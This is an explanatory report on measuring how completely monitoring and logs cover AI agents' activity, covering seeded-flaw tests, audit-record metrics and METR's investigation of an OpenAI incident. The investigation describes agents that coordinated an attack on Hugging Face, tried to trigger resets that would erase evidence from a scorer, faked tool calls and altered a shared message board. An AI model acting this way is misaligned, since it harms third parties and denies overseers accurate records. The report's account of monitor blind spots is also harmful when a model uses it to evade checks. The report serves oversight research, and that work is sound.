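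| Report the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review | No such share; Anthropic says it did not extensively test the summarising and human review that follow its monitor |
| Report the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate | No test of human reviewers; OpenAI lists reliability standards for them as future work |
| Report the time between an attack and its detection | Anthropic says people almost always review a transcript within a week; OpenAI gave times for one incident |
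| Make synthetic attacks resemble real ones | Apollo planted flaws in real transcripts to test Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Codex auto-review |

The companies have therefore partly met the recommendations on coverage and delay, but outsiders still can't tell what share of attacks a person would catch. In OpenAI's incident, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run was stopped after another two and a half hours. These times are encouraging, but they come from a single incident that the company chose to disclose, so they are weak evidence of the usual delay.

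Anthropic's figures also show that a small percentage can be a large number of transcripts. Its offline monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, which is one or two in every thousand, so they must read 50 to 100 million. A coverage gap of 0.1% would therefore be 50,000 to 100,000 transcripts a week. People read about 50 a week, at most one in a million of those the monitors read.

Pistillo and colleagues propose a measure that combines all of these losses. Testers would plant flaws across all agent activity, including unmonitored activity, and report the share that neither the monitors nor the people catch.

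- 50 fall where there is no monitoring, which leaves 950.
- The monitor flags 80% of those, or 760.
- A second filter keeps 90% of the flags, or 684.
- Reviewers recognise 85% of what they receive, or about 581.

The system catches 58% of the planted flaws, but a company that reported only its monitor's flag rate would publish 80%. Other fields already run such tests. The US Transportation Security Administration inserts images of fictitious weapons into airport screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results only the testers know. Pistillo and colleagues warn that these tests probably overstate real detection, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

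So far the companies have mostly measured their own coverage. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that independent evaluators should have employee-like access so that they can check whether monitors cover the activity that matters most. It recommends public reports at least every quarter, in which the evaluator states whether the company redacted anything material to the conclusions. In a pilot in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In October 2026, outside testers reported that training runs at OpenAI had gone unmonitored, and the company says it now monitors them.

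### A check that names the unmonitored steps

A company can also measure coverage for each run and reject results with incomplete coverage. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) describes software that does this for safety evaluations. For every step in which the agent used a risky tool, the software checks whether a named monitor recorded a numeric suspicion score. If any score is missing, it treats the evaluation's "pass" as unsupported and blocks the release.

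Solozobov demonstrates the check on two versions of a payments agent's run, each with three risky steps. In one version, the monitor scored all three steps, so the coverage ratio is 1.0 and the run passes. In the other, it scored only one, so the ratio is 0.333. The software lists the two unscored steps, a transfer and a record deletion, and blocks the release. Solozobov wrote both synthetic runs to show how the check behaves, so they are not evidence of how often real runs have such gaps.

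The list of steps is more useful than the ratio, because a reviewer can go straight to the transfer and the deletion. The check has two obvious weaknesses, though. A monitor that gave every step the same score would pass, and Solozobov stresses that coverage is not accuracy. The team that runs the check also decides which tools are risky, so it could pass by shortening the list. (By default, every step that uses a tool counts.)

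A requirement to score every risky step is also hard to meet. If a monitor fails independently on 4% of steps, about 87% of runs with 50 risky steps will have at least one gap. If rerunning the monitor cut the failure rate to 0.1%, only about 5% of such runs would have one.

Solozobov also scored real agent records for completeness, and two of them show why a single score is not enough. The software looked for 12 kinds of evidence, giving one point for each kind that was present and half a point for each that was partly there. A coding session and a web-research session both scored 0.458. The coding record had nothing to identify a monitor or scorer. The web-research record did, but it was short of raw messages and tool calls. Only the web-research record would help an investigator find out whether anyone had checked the agent's work.

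### Whether the record can answer the question

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, propose several measures of whether a record contains enough for a sound verdict.

- Action Coverage Rate is the share of relevant actions, such as file deletions and payments, that appear in the record at all.
- Record Fidelity is the share of the required details that survive for each recorded action.
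- Lifecycle Phase Coverage is the share of a run's phases, such as retries and approvals, that the record shows. Gap Burden is the amount that it leaves out.
- Structural Policy Decidability Rate is the share of the company's rules that someone could check from the record alone.

Suppose an agent takes 20 relevant actions and the log contains 18 of them, so the Action Coverage Rate is 90%. Each entry should give the tool, its inputs, its result, the time and any human approval, but the software never records approvals, so Record Fidelity is 80%. Even with both figures this high, nobody can check whether a deletion in the log followed a rule that agents may delete data only with approval. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if a rule depends on a detail missing from all the relevant entries, the answer is "undecidable", however many events the log holds.

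They treat "undecidable" as a third possible outcome, alongside "comply" and "violate". The detail missing from an undecidable case also shows the company what to fix. If half of all undecidable cases lack an approval field, adding that field will increase coverage more than buying a better monitor.

Missing phases can change the meaning of an action that the log records in full. In one of Nian and colleagues' examples, an agent reads customer records and sends an email. The log omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those events, an auditor can't tell whether the agent sent an ordinary email or bypassed the check. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in Lifecycle Phase Coverage. A log with no approval looks the same whether nobody gave approval or nobody recorded it. Software could distinguish these cases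 by marking the beginning and end of each phase.

Keeping good records need not slow agents down much. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

Protection against tampering doesn't make a record complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes completeness from integrity, because someone could remove entries from a log and then sign what remains. The signature would be valid, and only an independent count of the agent's actions would reveal the loss. The paper also proposes testing an auditing method by planting known violations, deleting parts of the record, and checking whether the method correctly answers "undecidable". Nobody has run that test on the paper's own method yet.

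### An investigation with gaps in its records

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a good example of how to report on incomplete records, because the investigators measured how much was missing.

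OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether the set was complete, the investigators drew random messages from the agents' shared message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They found the transcripts for only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI later found those for six of the 15, and in a larger check, the original set contained only roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

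OpenAI then searched for every transcript from the benchmark that mentioned the board, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators repeated the test with 100 random messages.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent, but its transcript ended before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a reset had erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
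| Found the agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found the agent whose script probably sent the message, but not when | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

These counts add up to 101. The report's text gives six messages, not seven, for the four middle rows, so one of those counts is probably one too high.

METR concludes from this test that the agents in the dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts contain only "a bit over 90%" of it. A report that gave only the higher figure would not show that parts of the transcripts are missing. Both figures are also uncertain. If 99 of 100 messages come from known agents, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 94.6% to almost 100%. For 93 of 100, it runs from about 86% to 97%. The test also covers only the main board, although agents communicated elsewhere too.

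Each agent ran inside a container, an isolated computing environment. Resetting the container erased the most recent part of the agent's transcript and its memory of that period. METR estimates that resets removed 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they had found the board. Some agents tried to cause resets to remove evidence that an automated scorer might penalize. The investigators saw no sign that this worked during the period they studied, but they note that a successful reset could have erased the evidence that it happened.

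At least 96 of the surviving transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which the agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The fakes METR found were small and obvious tests, and subtler ones would have been harder to detect.

The investigators also couldn't query the model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They therefore couldn't test how the model behaved in a similar situation, a limitation that a count of transcripts doesn't reflect.

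METR's wording reflects these limits. METR reports that some agents tried to alter the message board, that the investigators saw none succeed, and that material changes were unlikely. It adds that they "cannot rule it out" because OpenAI copied the board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights on the system. Readers can see what the investigators looked for, what they found and what they could have missed. Writing only "We found no evidence of tampering" would also have been true, but much less informative.

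### A line for the report

A company should take the total number of segments from a count that doesn't depend on the monitor, and report unjudged segments separately from cleared ones, much as medical researchers do with indeterminate results under the STARD guidelines. It should then give the worst-case bounds and the narrower range from a random audit.

The company should publish a separate line for each type of deployment, and another for high-risk actions. The bounds assume that the verdicts the monitor did give are correct, so the results of a seeded test belong beside them. For the invented week of 10,000 segments, with 300 verdicts lost in a server outage and 100 to refusals, the line would read:

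> Agents produced 10,000 segments, according to the servers' usage meter. The monitor gave a verdict on 9,600, and reviewers confirmed misconduct in 24 (0.25% of those judged). The other 400 (4.0%) have no verdict, 300 because of a server outage and 100 because the monitor refused to read them. Depending on what those 400 contain, the overall rate of misconduct is between 0.24% and 4.24%. Reviewers read a random 100 of the 400 and found misconduct in three, which gives an estimated overall rate of 0.36% (95% interval 0.26% to 0.58%).
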